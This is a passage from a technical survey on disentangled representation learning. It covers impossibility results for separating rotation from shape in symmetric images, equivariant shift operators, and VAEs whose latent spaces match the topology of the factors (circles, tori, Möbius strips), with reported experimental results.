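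Labelling the rotations helped only partly. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pairs of images showing the same digit at two angles, and supplied the angle between them. A fixed matrix rotated the first two latent variables by that angle and left the others unchanged, and the decoder then tried to produce the rotated digit. It succeeded on only some digits. The researchers also made 2,000 shapes by joining five random points with straight lines, and rotated each to ten angles. For many of these, the model produced a stereotyped shape instead of the one it had received.

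Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with more training might have done better, so they looked for a proof that perfect separation is impossible.

### Orbits and the black image

The orbit of an image is the set of images produced by applying each transformation in a group to it. For example, if an image is a row of three pixels and the group shifts the pixels sideways, with the last pixel returning to the front, the orbit of [1, 0, 0] consists of [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1].

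In a separated code, one block f_E records an image's position within its orbit, and another block f_I records which orbit the image belongs to. Under the symmetry-based definition of Higgins and colleagues, shifting the image must change f_E in a corresponding fixed way and leave f_I unchanged. Bouchacourt and colleagues also require f_E to take the same set of values on every orbit, since otherwise f_E would contain information about the shape.

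f_E must take three values on the orbit of [1, 0, 0]. But shifting the black image [0, 0, 0] leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member, and f_E can take only one value there. No encoder, continuous or not, can meet both requirements.

### Theorem 1

Bouchacourt and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that no continuous encoder can separate the action of a finite group on the whole Euclidean space ℝᴺ into its own subspace. Here ℝᴺ contains every possible image with N pixels. The proof assumes that a decoder can recover every image exactly, and it needs at least one image that some transformation changes:

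1. Choose an image whose orbit has at least two members. Since f_I is the same for all of them, f_E must give each a different value, or the decoder could not tell them apart.
2. The group is finite, so f_E takes a finite number of values on this orbit, and at least two.
3. f_E takes the same values on every other orbit, so these are its only values on all of ℝᴺ.
4. ℝᴺ is in one piece, and a continuous map can't send a space in one piece onto two or more separate points. This is a contradiction.

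The last step doesn't depend on symmetric images. The images [1 − t, t, 0] fade from [1, 0, 0] to [0, 1, 0], and a shift changes every image along the way. f_E must have different values at the two ends, but only three separate values are available, so it can't move gradually from one to the other.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves a more general result of this kind about canonicalization, which means turning every input to a standard pose. An encoder that separated pose from shape would let us do this by reading the pose and undoing it. The paper shows that, for a finite group, no continuous canonicalization exists even on the inputs without symmetry, if those inputs form a connected space.

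Half turns of 28 × 28 images meet this condition. If a half turn leaves an image unchanged, 392 of its 784 pixels determine the rest, so these symmetric images form a 392-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional image space. Removing that subspace leaves the space connected, so excluding the symmetric images from the space of all images is not enough.

For continuous rotations, Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalization exists for drawings of two or more numbered points in the plane. For example, the rule "turn the drawing until point 1 lies to the right of the centre" fails when point 1 is at the centre, even though the other points may still show the orientation clearly.

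The conditions in Theorem 1 are stricter than those on Bouchacourt and colleagues' supervised model, which let the first two latent numbers take any values as long as they turned with the image. But the Borsuk–Ulam theorem rules out complete success for that model too. We can choose three independent patterns of light and dark that a half turn changes into their negatives, mix them with weights (a, b, c), where a² + b² + c² = 1, and add the result to a grey background. These images form a sphere, and a half turn takes each one to the opposite point.

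The theorem implies that a continuous encoder gives the same two numbers to some pair of opposite images. A half turn must also reverse the sign of both numbers, so both are zero. The other latent numbers don't change with rotation, so the decoder produces the same output for this image and its half turn, although the two pictures differ.

### The nearly symmetric triangle

A picture of an equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°. A small dent in one corner makes the original and turned pictures different, and f_E must give them clearly different values. If the angle is represented as a point on the unit circle, those values are √3, or about 1.73, apart. Along the straight path between the two pictures, the encoder must then change at an average rate of at least 17 if their pixel distance is 0.1, and at least 173 if it is 0.01. As the dent disappears, the rate grows without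 limit because the pictures converge while their values stay √3 apart, so f_E can't be continuous at the perfect triangle. The same happens around every symmetric image that a small change can make asymmetric.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that f_I can't be differentiable at a symmetric image. Denting one corner of the triangle gives the same shape as denting another, so f_I must change at the same rate in both cases. If f_I were differentiable, it would also change at that rate when both corners get half a dent, even though that gives a different shape.

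But their argument shows only that f_I can't distinguish these shapes to first order. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness a and b, and the group swaps them. Then f_I = (a + b, (a − b)²) is differentiable everywhere and still takes a different value on each orbit. The difficulty moves to the decoder, which must take a square root to recover the difference between a and b, and the square root is infinitely steep at zero.

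### Which data sets escape

Theorem 1 covers every possible image, including black squares and random noise, but a real data set contains only a tiny fraction of them. If pictures of the digit 4 at ten different angles never look alike, they form ten separate groups, and a continuous encoder can give each group its own value. If the data also include all the angles in between, the groups join into a ring, and the encoder can map each angle to a point on a circle. The models' success on the digit 4 is consistent with this.

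Two-thirds of the images in dSprites have rotational symmetry. The dataset has three equally common shapes, and only the heart has no rotational symmetry. A quarter turn about its centre leaves the square unchanged, and a half turn leaves the ellipse unchanged, apart from small effects of the pixel grid. For squares and ellipses, the recorded orientation therefore contains information that is missing from the picture.

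Exact symmetry is rare in MNIST because the digits are handwritten. But a plainly written 0, 1 or 8 looks almost the same upside down, and these three digits make up about 30% of the dataset. The 6 and 9 aren't symmetric, but they still cause a conflict. An upside-down 6 looks like an upright 9, so the encoder has to give two nearly identical pictures angles 180 degrees apart. Dinh and Deny left the 9 out of their rotated digits in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) to avoid this confusion. A circular coordinate for the angle, like the one van Hulst and colleagues used for rotated MNIST digits, doesn't remove the conflict by itself.

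Near symmetry or too little training could explain the failures on the 2,000 shapes, but exact symmetry can't, because five random points almost never form an exactly symmetric shape. Bouchacourt and colleagues report reconstruction errors only as averages over all test images. Comparing the errors for nearly symmetric shapes with those for the rest would have tested their explanation more directly.

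### A factor as an operator on the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that a factor doesn't need its own coordinates. In their definition, each kind of transformation has an operator, a rule that may change the whole code. The encoder f must be equivariant with respect to these operators, so that f(g·x) = ψ_g f(x). Unlike the definition by Higgins and colleagues, theirs doesn't require transformations of different blocks to commute, so it also covers combinations of translations and rotations.

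The proposed shift operator handles rotations in K equal steps. It divides the code into groups of K numbers. Turning the image by k steps moves each number k places along its group, and numbers that pass the end wrap around to the beginning.

A linear encoder W is enough for this operator. If the matrix φ_k rotates the image by k steps and ψ_k is the corresponding shift operator, W must satisfy Wφ_k = ψ_kW. By a standard result on finite groups, an invertible W exists exactly when φ_k and ψ_k have the same trace for every k. The trace of a matrix that only rearranges pixels is the number of pixels that stay in place. If every pixel moves, the trace is zero, which matches the trace of the shift operator.

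By contrast, a matrix that turns two of 800 latent numbers by 36° and leaves the rest alone has a trace of 798 + 2 cos 36°, or about 799.6. No invertible linear encoder can match it to the rotation of images. (The argument is only approximate for turns of 36°, because the pixels don't land exactly on other pixels.)

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained models with both operators. They also trained a version of the shift model that isn't told the angle or distance between the two images, so it estimates the shift by comparing the two images' codes. The table gives the mean squared error on test images. Translations wrap around the edges of the picture.

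| Test images | Operator on two numbers | Shift operator | Shift operator, transformation not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, 10 horizontal translations | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Shapes, 10 vertical translations | 0.0353 | 0.0052 | 0.0115 |
| MNIST, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| MNIST, 10 horizontal translations | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |
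| MNIST, 10 vertical translations | 0.0857 | 0.0062 | not tested |

The paper doesn't state whether the first column of errors comes from linear or convolutional encoders. If the encoders were linear, the comparison is weak evidence about deeper networks, because the trace argument had already ruled out success for linear ones. A separate score measures how well each operator captures the transformation, and lower is better. With linear encoders, the shift operator scored 0.0020 and the operator on two numbers scored 0.0106.

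For combined transformations, the model applied one shift operator after another, with a learned linear layer in between. With 4 rotations and 25 positions, the error was 0.0049 on the shapes and 0.0040 on MNIST.

### Blocks that turn at different speeds

The Fourier form of the shift operator shows why one block isn't enough. Take twelve pixels x₀, …, x₁₁ spaced evenly around a ring, so that turning the image by 30° moves every value one place along. Define

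c_m = Σⱼ xⱼ ω^(mj), with ω = e^(2πi/12)

Multiplying a complex number by ω turns it by 30°. If the image turns by k steps, c_m becomes ω^(mk) c_m, so c_m turns m times as far as the image. The pixel values are real numbers, so c₇ to c₁₁ only repeat information from c₁ to c₅. This leaves c₀, which never changes; c₁ to c₅, five pairs of real numbers that turn one to five times as far as the image; and c₆, which changes sign at every step. Bouchacourt and colleagues used this form in most of their later experiments because it takes less computation.

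Now let x₀, x₄ and x₈ be 1 and the other pixels 0, which gives the corners of an equilateral triangle. Then c_m = 1 + ω^(4m) + ω^(8m). If m is a multiple of 3, all three terms are 1, so c₀, c₃ and c₆ equal 3. Otherwise the terms are arrows 120° apart, which cancel, so the other blocks, including c₁, are zero. Block 3 turns by 90° at each step, so it returns to its starting value after four steps, when the triangle does.

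An encoder whose only rotating block is a pair of latent numbers that turns by the same angle as the image can't store the triangle's angle, even if the encoder is nonlinear. Turning the triangle by 120° leaves the image unchanged, so the code must also stay unchanged. But the same turn rotates the block by 120°, and the only pair of numbers unchanged by that rotation is (0, 0). Since the remaining latent numbers don't depend on the angle, the triangle has the same code at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The decoder must therefore produce one output for four different pictures, and the output that minimizes squared error is a uniform ring with brightness ¼. A block that turned by three times the image's angle would work for the triangle, but it would give an asymmetric shape the same code at 0° and 120°.

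The full set of blocks also avoids the jump at the nearly symmetric triangle. Brightening the corner x₀ by a small amount ε makes c₁ equal to ε, and brightening x₄ instead makes c₁ equal to εω⁴. These two values differ in direction by 120° but are only 1.73ε apart. The angle of block 1 still jumps when ε passes through zero, but the code changes gradually.

### What a person can read from such a code

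No coordinate of this code represents the angle, and a latent traversal of one block doesn't rotate the picture. For example, if only x₀ is 1, the picture is a single bright dot and every c_m equals 1. Turning c₁ alone by 30° leaves the dot in place and adds a faint ripple around the ring that changes no pixel by more than 0.09. To move the dot one place around the ring, each block has to turn by its own multiple of 30°.

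A person can still use the operator to produce a given picture turned by 30°, and can compare the codes of two pictures of the same shape to find the angle between them, up to the shape's own symmetry. But the code of one picture doesn't give its angle relative to an agreed upright position. Even the direction of rotation may be undetermined. In one run of the model that never received the angle, the operator for clockwise turns corresponded to anticlockwise turns of the image.

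Information about the shape is still present, but in the same coordinates as the angle. The length of each block and the product of c₁² with the complex conjugate of c₂ stay the same when the image turns. One can compute such quantities and use them to recognise shapes, but they aren't familiar labels such as "heart" or "square".

The definition also barely constrains the encoder. If the encoder copies the image, rotating the copied pixels is a suitable operator, so the raw pixels already count as disentangled. Bouchacourt and colleagues' linear encoders don't compress the image either, since they use 784 or 800 latent numbers for 784 pixels. The operators give precise control over known transformations, but the latent variables are no longer the short list of readable numbers that made disentanglement attractive.

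### Later work on symmetric images and operators

*Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022) keeps an object's pose, including its angle, in a separate part of the code from its class. The method assumes that every transformation except the identity changes the image, which excludes symmetric objects.

In *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption. Their encoder returns a set of possible rotations and a separate vector for the orbit. An equilateral triangle should get three angles 120° apart, and an asymmetric shape only one. They train the encoder on pairs of images related by a known rotation, with an extra loss term that keeps the set as small as possible. They tested it on patterns of one to five arrows and on solids such as a cube, which 24 rotations leave unchanged.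 They report that allowing for symmetry improves the representations.

A person can read such a set directly, and it accurately describes an ambiguous picture. But the ideal set still changes abruptly when a dent disappears, because the dented triangle has one orientation angle and the perfect triangle has three. Dym and colleagues restore continuity by giving several candidate rotations weights that vary gradually with the input. In a drawing made of points, each candidate is the rotation that would bring one of the points to a fixed direction, and points near the centre get no weight. A dented triangle and a perfect one then have almost the same weighted candidates. The model averages its output over all the candidates, so it no longer assigns the drawing a single orientation.

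Dinh and Deny used operators to recognise digits at angles missing from the training data. They placed MNIST digits on random checkerboards and trained a small classifier and a linear encoder with 70 latent numbers on rotations of up to 72° in either direction. At test time, the operator turns the code back to a standard pose before classification. If the angle is unknown, the model estimates it by comparing the candidate codes with reference examples. The table gives the percentage of digits each version classified correctly.

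| Model | 0° | 108° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 77.3 | 31.7 | 25.6 |
| Shift operator, angle given | 95.9 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Shift operator, angle estimated | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.6 |
| Learned operator, angle estimated | 85.4 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The learned operator started as a random rotation matrix. Dinh and Deny did not have to specify that the digits turned in ten steps, because an extra loss term only encouraged the operator's 70th power to be the identity. The operator did less well on horizontal translations, where its accuracy when the shift was estimated fell from about 92% for unshifted digits to 72% for the largest shift.

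With 2,000 reference examples, the model estimated the angle correctly for about 72% of the rotated digits and classified 87% correctly. Symmetry may explain part of the difference, since a 0 or an 8 looks almost the same after a half turn.

Dinh and Deny write that nobody has yet shown such methods to work on large, complex data sets for transformations outside the training range. The methods also don't guarantee that a learned operator remains accurate beyond that range. Rotating a solid object in depth is harder still, because the rotation hides some surfaces and reveals others, so rearranging the pixels can't reproduce it. Both papers cite experiments by Dupont and colleagues (2020) in which a nonlinear encoder with an operator on the whole code reproduced such rotations, but the theory of the shift operator doesn't cover them.

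## Building the latent space with the right topology

The shift operator doesn't keep a separate coordinate for the angle. A VAE can keep one if we know the shape of the factor space and give the latent space the same shape. Van Hulst and colleagues (June 2026) describe a general way to do this. Their method fixes the mismatch between the factors and the Gaussian prior, but they need labelled examples to determine what each coordinate means.

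### Why a ring in a Gaussian latent space closes up

An ordinary VAE with two latent coordinates can arrange the codes of a turning mug in a ring. Suppose every code is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and the centres of the clouds lie on a circle of radius r around the origin. The KL term for each photograph is then

KL = r²/2 + σ² − 1 − ln σ²

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, uses the fact that a decoder can undo any stretching of the latent space. Stretching therefore doesn't change the reconstructions, so a fully trained model has the scale with the lowest KL term. At that scale, each latent coordinate has a mean square of 1 over the data set. For the ring, this means r²/2 + σ² = 1, so the KL term is −ln σ². The model can lower it only by widening the clouds, which forces the ring to shrink.

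| Cloud width σ | Ring radius r | KL term in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.41 | 4.61 |
| 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

At σ = 0.71 the clouds overlap so much that the density of codes no longer dips at the centre, although their means still form a ring. A larger β gives the KL term more weight and moves the best solution down the table. Let k = r²/(2σ²), and suppose the data points lie on a circle of radius a and the decoder has variance s². When k is small, the ring lowers the reconstruction loss by about k a²/(2s²) and adds about βk to the KL part of the loss. Once β exceeds a²/(2s²), the ring adds more to the loss than it removes, so it disappears and every photograph gets the same code.

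The KL term of a circular latent variable with a uniform prior depends on the width of the cloud but not on its position, so it doesn't pull the cloud towards a centre. For narrow clouds, van Hulst and colleagues approximate this term by ½(ln 2π − ln σ² − 1), with σ in radians. The ring in the first row of the table locates the angle to within about 0.071 radians and has a KL term of 4.6 nats, whereas the circular variable achieves the same precision with 3.1 nats. A large β can still widen the clouds until the code carries no information.

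### Assembling a space from circles, intervals and lines

Van Hulst and colleagues give each elementary factor its own kind of cloud and prior:

| Factor space | Cloud from the encoder | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Gaussian | standard Gaussian |
| Half-line | exponential | exponential |
| Interval from 0 to 1 | Kumaraswamy | uniform |
| Circle | wrapped normal | uniform |

A wrapped normal is a Gaussian wound around a circle. The Kumaraswamy distribution is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters. A simple formula turns a uniform random number into a sample from it. For the mug, we would combine three intervals for position and size with one circle for the angle.

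The combination stays easy to train because the KL term splits by coordinate. If both the cloud and the prior are products, q(z|x) = ∏ⱼ qⱼ(zⱼ|x) and p(z) = ∏ⱼ pⱼ(zⱼ), the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[Σⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ)] = Σⱼ KL(qⱼ ‖ pⱼ)

In the last step, each logarithm involves only one coordinate, so averaging over the others has no effect. We can therefore replace a Gaussian coordinate with a circular one without recalculating the rest. The split applies to the cloud of one image at a time, so it doesn't make the coordinates independent over the whole data set. If the photographer lowers the camera near the middle of the table, the codes for size and position will still depend on each other.

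Skopek, Ganea and Bécigneul (2019), in *Mixed-curvature Variational Autoencoders*, had already developed a VAE that combines flat, spherical and hyperbolic latent spaces, the last of which suit tree-like data. They aimed to match curvature, while van Hulst and colleagues match the way a space closes up on itself.

The encoder specifies an angle by scaling two outputs to form a vector of length 1, as in the circular VAEs of Esmaeili and colleagues. The angle is undefined only when both outputs are zero, which Van Hulst and colleagues say never occurs in practice. The decoder receives the cosine and sine of the sampled angle, so 0° and 360° give it the same input.

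### A Möbius strip in four steps

Products can't represent every factor space. Pictures of a straight wire crossing a round window are one example. We can describe the wire by a direction θ perpendicular to it and a number h for its position along that direction, with h = ½ at the window's centre. The pairs (h, θ) and (1 − h, θ + 180°) describe the same wire, because we can measure in either direction, so the space of wires is a Möbius strip.

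A quotient is a space made by treating certain points of a larger space as the same point. For the wire, the larger space is the cylinder of all pairs (h, θ), and the symmetry τ pairs each point (h, θ) with (1 − h, θ + 180°). The half of the cylinder with θ from 0° to 180° already represents every wire, and τ joins the two ends of this half with a flip, like the ends of a twisted paper strip. The method has four steps.

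**1. Choose the parts.** The cylinder is the product of an interval for h and a circle for θ.

**2. Choose the distributions.** The encoder returns a Kumaraswamy cloud for h and a wrapped normal for θ, both with uniform priors. On the cylinder the KL term splits as before, but the Möbius strip needs a correction because its area is half as large:

KL(strip) = KL(cylinder) − ln 2 + E_q[ln(1 + ratio)]

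The ratio is the cloud's density at the partner point τ(z) divided by its density at z. A narrow cloud has almost no density at the partner point, so its KL term falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For a uniform cloud, the ratio is 1 and the correction vanishes. Because the correction depends on both coordinates together, the KL term no longer splits completely by coordinate. Van Hulst and colleagues estimate the average in the correction by sampling.

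**3. Give the decoder inputs that respect the symmetry.** The two descriptions of a wire must produce the same picture. To find suitable inputs, we take simple functions on the cylinder and average each over a point and its partner. The functions cos θ, sin θ and h − ½ all change sign under τ, so their averages are zero. The product of any two of them keeps its sign and survives. After removing redundant combinations, van Hulst and colleagues keep five inputs:

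cos 2θ, sin 2θ, (h − ½)², (h − ½) cos θ, (h − ½) sin θ

For example, (0.8, 30°) and (0.2, 210°) both give the inputs 0.50, 0.87, 0.09, 0.26 and 0.15. No other point of the cylinder does, because the first two inputs determine θ up to half a turn, and the last two then determine h for each θ. Van Hulst and colleagues prove that suitable inputs exist for every finite symmetry group acting smoothly on the larger space.

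**4. Fixing the coordinates.** Some training images, called anchors, are assigned positions in the latent space. An extra loss term penalises the squared distance between each anchor's assigned position and the centre of its cloud.

These steps fix the prior and the decoder, but each wire still has two codes, and the encoder must output one of them. Suppose a wire through the centre makes half a turn. The final picture is the same as the first, so the encoder must return the same code. But if the code has changed continuously to match the wire, θ has advanced by 180° and the code has reached the partner point. No continuous encoder can therefore be correct for every wire. A jump between partners would be harmless because both decode to the same picture, but a continuous network must pass through codes for other wires on the way. As with one turning object on a line, the resulting errors can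 occupy a region so small that they barely affect average scores.

### Projective spaces and rotations

The same construction gives projective spaces, in which opposite points of a sphere count as one point. For example, a pencil with two identical ends looks the same whether it points in direction n or −n, so its orientations form the projective plane. The decoder can receive the products of pairs of coordinates of n, which don't change when n changes sign.

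Van Hulst and colleagues point out that SO(3) also belongs to this family, since it is the 3-sphere of unit quaternions with q and −q identified. A model can use a uniform prior on the 3-sphere and give the decoder products of quaternion components, such as q₁q₂, from which the decoder can compute the rotation matrix. This builds SO(3) as one block, without splitting it into independent coordinates.

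A continuous encoder still can't output the right quaternion for every rotation. The two-vector encoder of Falorsi and colleagues avoids this problem. Van Hulst and colleagues list SO(3) among the spaces they can build, but their experiments cover only cylinders, tori, a Möbius strip, and digits rotated or shifted in the image plane.

### Tests on a cylinder, a torus and a Möbius strip

For each of these three spaces, van Hulst and colleagues drew 2,000 points uniformly and mapped them to observations of 50 numbers, using a fixed nonlinear network and a little noise. They trained on 80% of the points and compared each model with a Gaussian VAE that had the same number of latent coordinates. Since the same β can regularise two kinds of latent space differently, they tuned β for each model so that the unweighted KL terms were about equal.

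Two of their measures look beyond the training error. For prior consistency, they decode a sample from the prior, encode and decode the result again, and measure the difference between the two decoded observations. A large difference suggests that the prior reaches places the encoder doesn't use. Geodesic stress compares distances between true factors with distances between codes. If d is a true distance divided by the average true distance, and δ is the corresponding latent distance divided by its own average, then

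stress = √(Σ(d − δ)² / Σd²)

where the sums run over all pairs of points. A score of 0 means that the two sets of distances are proportional. In the table, lower is better in every column except the KL term, which only shows how closely the models match.

| Space | Model | KL | Training error | Prior consistency | Geodesic stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Gaussian | 4.36 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.296 |
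| Cylinder | Gaussian with a repelling centre | 4.35 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| Cylinder | cylinder | 4.37 | 0.140 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Cylinder | cylinder with anchors | 4.40 | 0.137 | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| Torus | Gaussian | 5.03 | 0.165 | 0.131 | 0.394 |
| Torus | torus | 5.17 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.250 |
| Torus | torus with anchors | 5.12 | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.231 |
| Möbius strip | Gaussian | 4.37 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.327 |
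| Möbius strip | Möbius strip | 3.93 | 0.167 | 0.078 | 0.294 |
| Möbius strip | Möbius strip with anchors | 4.48 | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.067 |

On the cylinder, the matched latent space reduced the stress from 0.296 to 0.082 without any anchors. Part of this gap comes from how stress is measured. In a flat latent space, the shortest path between two points on a ring cuts across the hole, so even a perfect ring would have a stress of about 0.12. The Gaussian model's stress was much higher than that. Adding a loss term that pushes codes away from the origin did not reduce its stress, although it slightly improved prior consistency.

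The torus model lowered the stress from 0.394 to 0.250, but its prior consistency was worse than the Gaussian model's until van Hulst and colleagues added anchors. They attribute the poorer consistency to the freedom to rotate both circles, which they say forces the decoder to handle all rotations at once. That seems unlikely, because a trained decoder needs to work with only one encoder and one choice of rotation. The training failures that Esmaeili and colleagues found on circular latent spaces are a more plausible cause, and anchors could help prevent them.

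Without anchors, the Möbius model often set h close to ½ for every input, which lowered the KL term but discarded the wire's distance from the centre and raised the training error to 0.167. It still had the best prior consistency of the three models, because a model that doesn't encode a factor can be perfectly consistent on the others. With anchors, the model used h, and the stress fell to 0.067. Van Hulst and colleagues conclude that the unanchored model was stuck in a poor solution, since an extra penalty can't improve the best achievable value of the objective. But the training error is only one part of that objective, and the two models also had different KL terms.

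The experiments also varied β from 0.01 to 10, with 50 random seeds for each space. At equal KL divergence, the torus model reconstructed better than the Gaussian one across almost the whole range. The cylinder model and the Möbius model with anchors also outperformed the Gaussian one once β passed a threshold somewhere below 0.3. When β is very small, the prior has little influence, so its topology matters less.

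### Why the right topology does not settle the meaning

Matching the topology does not remove the ambiguity of the rotated Gaussian. The decoder can undo any homeomorphism φ from the latent space to itself, so applying φ changes the codes but not the reconstructions.

On a cylinder with angle θ and size h, φ could turn every angle by the same amount, which does little harm, although 0° would no longer mean an upright mug. But φ could also send (h, θ) to (h, θ + 360° × h), which twists the cylinder once along its length. Changing only the mug's size then changes both coordinates. On a torus, replacing (θ₁, θ₂) with (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂) mixes the factors in a similar way. The twist and the torus map both preserve the uniform prior.

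Van Hulst and colleagues write that nothing in the training objective determines which homeomorphism the model learns. This is exactly true for rotations of a circle but too strong for the two mixtures. The mixtures tilt the clouds, so the objective may score some coordinates better than others, as it does in β-VAE, but nothing in it ensures that the coordinates people would name score best.

Anchors add the missing information only at the points where they are placed. For the cylinder, van Hulst and colleagues used eight, at four angles on each of the two edges, h = 0 and h = 1. The twist above leaves all eight in place, since it turns one edge by 0° and the other by 360°. An anchor at h = ½ would rule out this twist, but no finite set of anchors rules out every homeomorphism. The low stress of the anchored model suggests that its network learned a simple map between the anchors, which is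 a result of training and not of the topology.

### Rotated and shifted digits

To test the method on images, van Hulst and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from MNIST through all angles. They avoided the problem of symmetric images by using only the digits 6 and 7, which look different after every rotation. The data contained 500 examples of each digit, each at 180 random angles, for a total of 180,000 images. One circular coordinate represented the angle, and two Gaussian coordinates were free to represent the digit and its style. Anchors at 30 evenly spaced angles applied only to the circular coordinate.

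At a KL term of roughly 15 to 17 nats, the anchored model had a training error of 0.115, against 0.121 for a Gaussian VAE with three coordinates. The models differed more on the other two measures. Prior consistency improved from 0.117 with the Gaussian VAE to 0.043 with the anchored model, and geodesic stress fell from 0.625 to 0.325. When van Hulst and colleagues moved the circular coordinate through a full turn, the decoded digit rotated once and returned to its starting image.

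The Gaussian model failed the same test, but the comparison was not quite fair. The model spread the angle over all three coordinates, and the test moved around a circle in only two of them. A loop that followed the actual codes might have produced a better sequence. The result still shows that nobody can read the angle from a fixed pair of the model's coordinates.

In a second experiment, the digits 3, 4 and 7 moved horizontally and vertically and wrapped around at the edges, so their positions formed a torus. All models reconstructed the images about equally well. The stress was 0.404 for the Gaussian model, 0.362 for a torus model without anchors and 0.164 for a torus model with 16 anchor positions per digit. Most of the gain on these images therefore came from the anchors' labels, which the Gaussian model didn't receive. An anchored Gaussian model would have helped to separate the effects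 of the labels and the topology.

### Labelled transformations instead of labelled positions

LSBD-VAE, named after linear symmetry-based disentanglement, builds on the diffusion VAE of Pérez Rey and colleagues, so it too starts with a latent space of the right topology. Its labels, however, describe how one image differs from another rather than where each image belongs in the latent space.

Suppose three pictures show the same object after turns of 0°, 40° and 100°, and the encoder puts them at 15°, 57° and 112° on its circle. Undoing the known turns gives 15°, 17° and 12°. If the encoder were equivariant, these three values would be equal, so the loss penalises their spread. In general, for pictures that known transformations g₁, …, g_M produce from one original, the loss is

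(1/M) Σₘ ‖ρ(gₘ)⁻¹zₘ − z̄‖²

Here zₘ is the code of picture m, ρ(gₘ) is the matrix that should act on the code when gₘ acts on the object, and z̄ is the average of the codes after undoing the transformations.

Under ρ, each kind of transformation acts on only one block, so this loss excludes the mixtures that anchors may miss. On the torus, for example, a horizontal shift must leave the second circle unchanged, and a vertical shift the first. Adding 20° to every code doesn't change the differences between them, so the loss doesn't fix the starting angle, but a single anchor could.

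The paper that introduced LSBD-VAE also measures how far ordinary models are from this ideal, using a score that is 0 for a perfectly linear disentangled representation. On pictures of a square that slides in two directions and wraps around the edges, a plain VAE averaged 0.63 over ten runs and β-VAE 0.73, with large variation between runs. The paper reports that LSBD-VAE can learn linear disentangled representations when only a limited part of the data has transformation labels. These labels are easy to obtain when a robot or an experimenter causes the change, but photographs collected from the internet rarely have them.

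### A topological loss without labels

*Disentanglement Learning via Topology* (Balabin, Voronkova and colleagues, 2023) introduces TopDis, which needs no labels. It keeps the flat latent space and Gaussian prior instead of building in a circle, and adds a loss term to an existing method such as β-VAE. At each training step, TopDis shifts a whole batch of codes along one randomly chosen coordinate and decodes both the original and shifted codes. The loss term is large if the two batches of pictures have different topological structures.

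The shift preserves the Gaussian distribution:

z′ = F⁻¹(F(z) + C)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of that coordinate. With a standard Gaussian and C = 1/8, a code at 0 moves to 0.32 and a code at 1 moves to 1.83. Codes above 1.15 would leave the distribution, so the method omits them from the comparison.

To compare the batches, the method links all pictures whose distance is below a threshold, then gradually raises the threshold so that separate groups of pictures join. The resulting measure, Representation Topology Divergence, grows when matching groups join at different thresholds in the two batches. In an example with dSprites, the divergence was zero when every shape was moved to the right by the same amount or when every shape was rescaled, and large when each shape was changed at random.

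The table shows how adding TopDis changed two scores on dSprites (higher is better).

| Method | MIG | MIG with TopDis | DCI disentanglement | DCI with TopDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.272 ± 0.101 | 0.348 ± 0.028 | 0.440 ± 0.102 | 0.506 ± 0.050 |
| FactorVAE | 0.295 ± 0.049 | 0.356 ± 0.025 | 0.534 ± 0.029 | 0.521 ± 0.044 |

Three of the four scores improved, and MIG also varied less between runs. Balabin and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that changing a true factor is a homeomorphism, so it must preserve topological features. The converse doesn't hold, because moving every shape one step right and one step up changes two factors and is also a homeomorphism. This move also leaves the pixel distances between the shapes unchanged. If TopDis favours horizontal over diagonal movement, the reason must be the particular shift or the distances, not topology alone.

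The TopDis paper's claim that the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply to its method needs qualification. The theorem allows a method to succeed when its inductive biases suit the data, and the TopDis loss is one such bias. TopDis also can't give orientation a circular coordinate, because each of its latent coordinates is still a line.

### Knowing the topology beforehand

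Van Hulst and colleagues list having to specify the topology in advance as a limitation, and they regard learning it from data as an open problem. The choice is easy for a mug on a turntable, but in less controlled data it requires knowing which factors vary, how far each one ranges and which states look the same, and learning this is already much of the work of finding the factors.

The right choice also depends on the photographs, as well as the object. If they show the mug turning through only 300°, the angles form an interval. A circular latent variable with a uniform prior will then also generate pictures at the missing angles, where there is no data to support them. If the photographs show either a mug at any angle or a plain ball, the factor space consists of a circle and a separate point. Van Hulst and colleagues note that such disconnected spaces need a mixture prior, and that the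 KL term then no longer splits into a sum over coordinates. Their construction also excludes some connected surfaces, such as that of a doughnut with two holes.

*Topological Autoencoders* (2019) introduces a loss for preserving the connectivity of the data in the codes at several scales, so nobody has to specify the manifold in advance. But the loss can only rearrange codes within a given latent space. If the data form a torus and the latent space is a plane, some different observations will share a code however the codes are arranged. A latent space with more dimensions could hold the torus, but it wouldn't provide two circular coordinates that a person could read.

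## Hue and size: the right topology with the wrong distances

A latent space can have the same topology as the factor space and still arrange the factors badly, because topology doesn't specify distances. Suppose pictures of a coloured square on a black background vary only in hue and size. Hue runs around a colour wheel and size along an interval, so the factor space is a cylinder, which van Hulst and colleagues know how to build. But the same small change of hue alters the picture of a large square more than that of a small one, even if hue and size are independent. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) analyses this effect and proposes a method that accounts for it.

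### How fast each factor changes the picture

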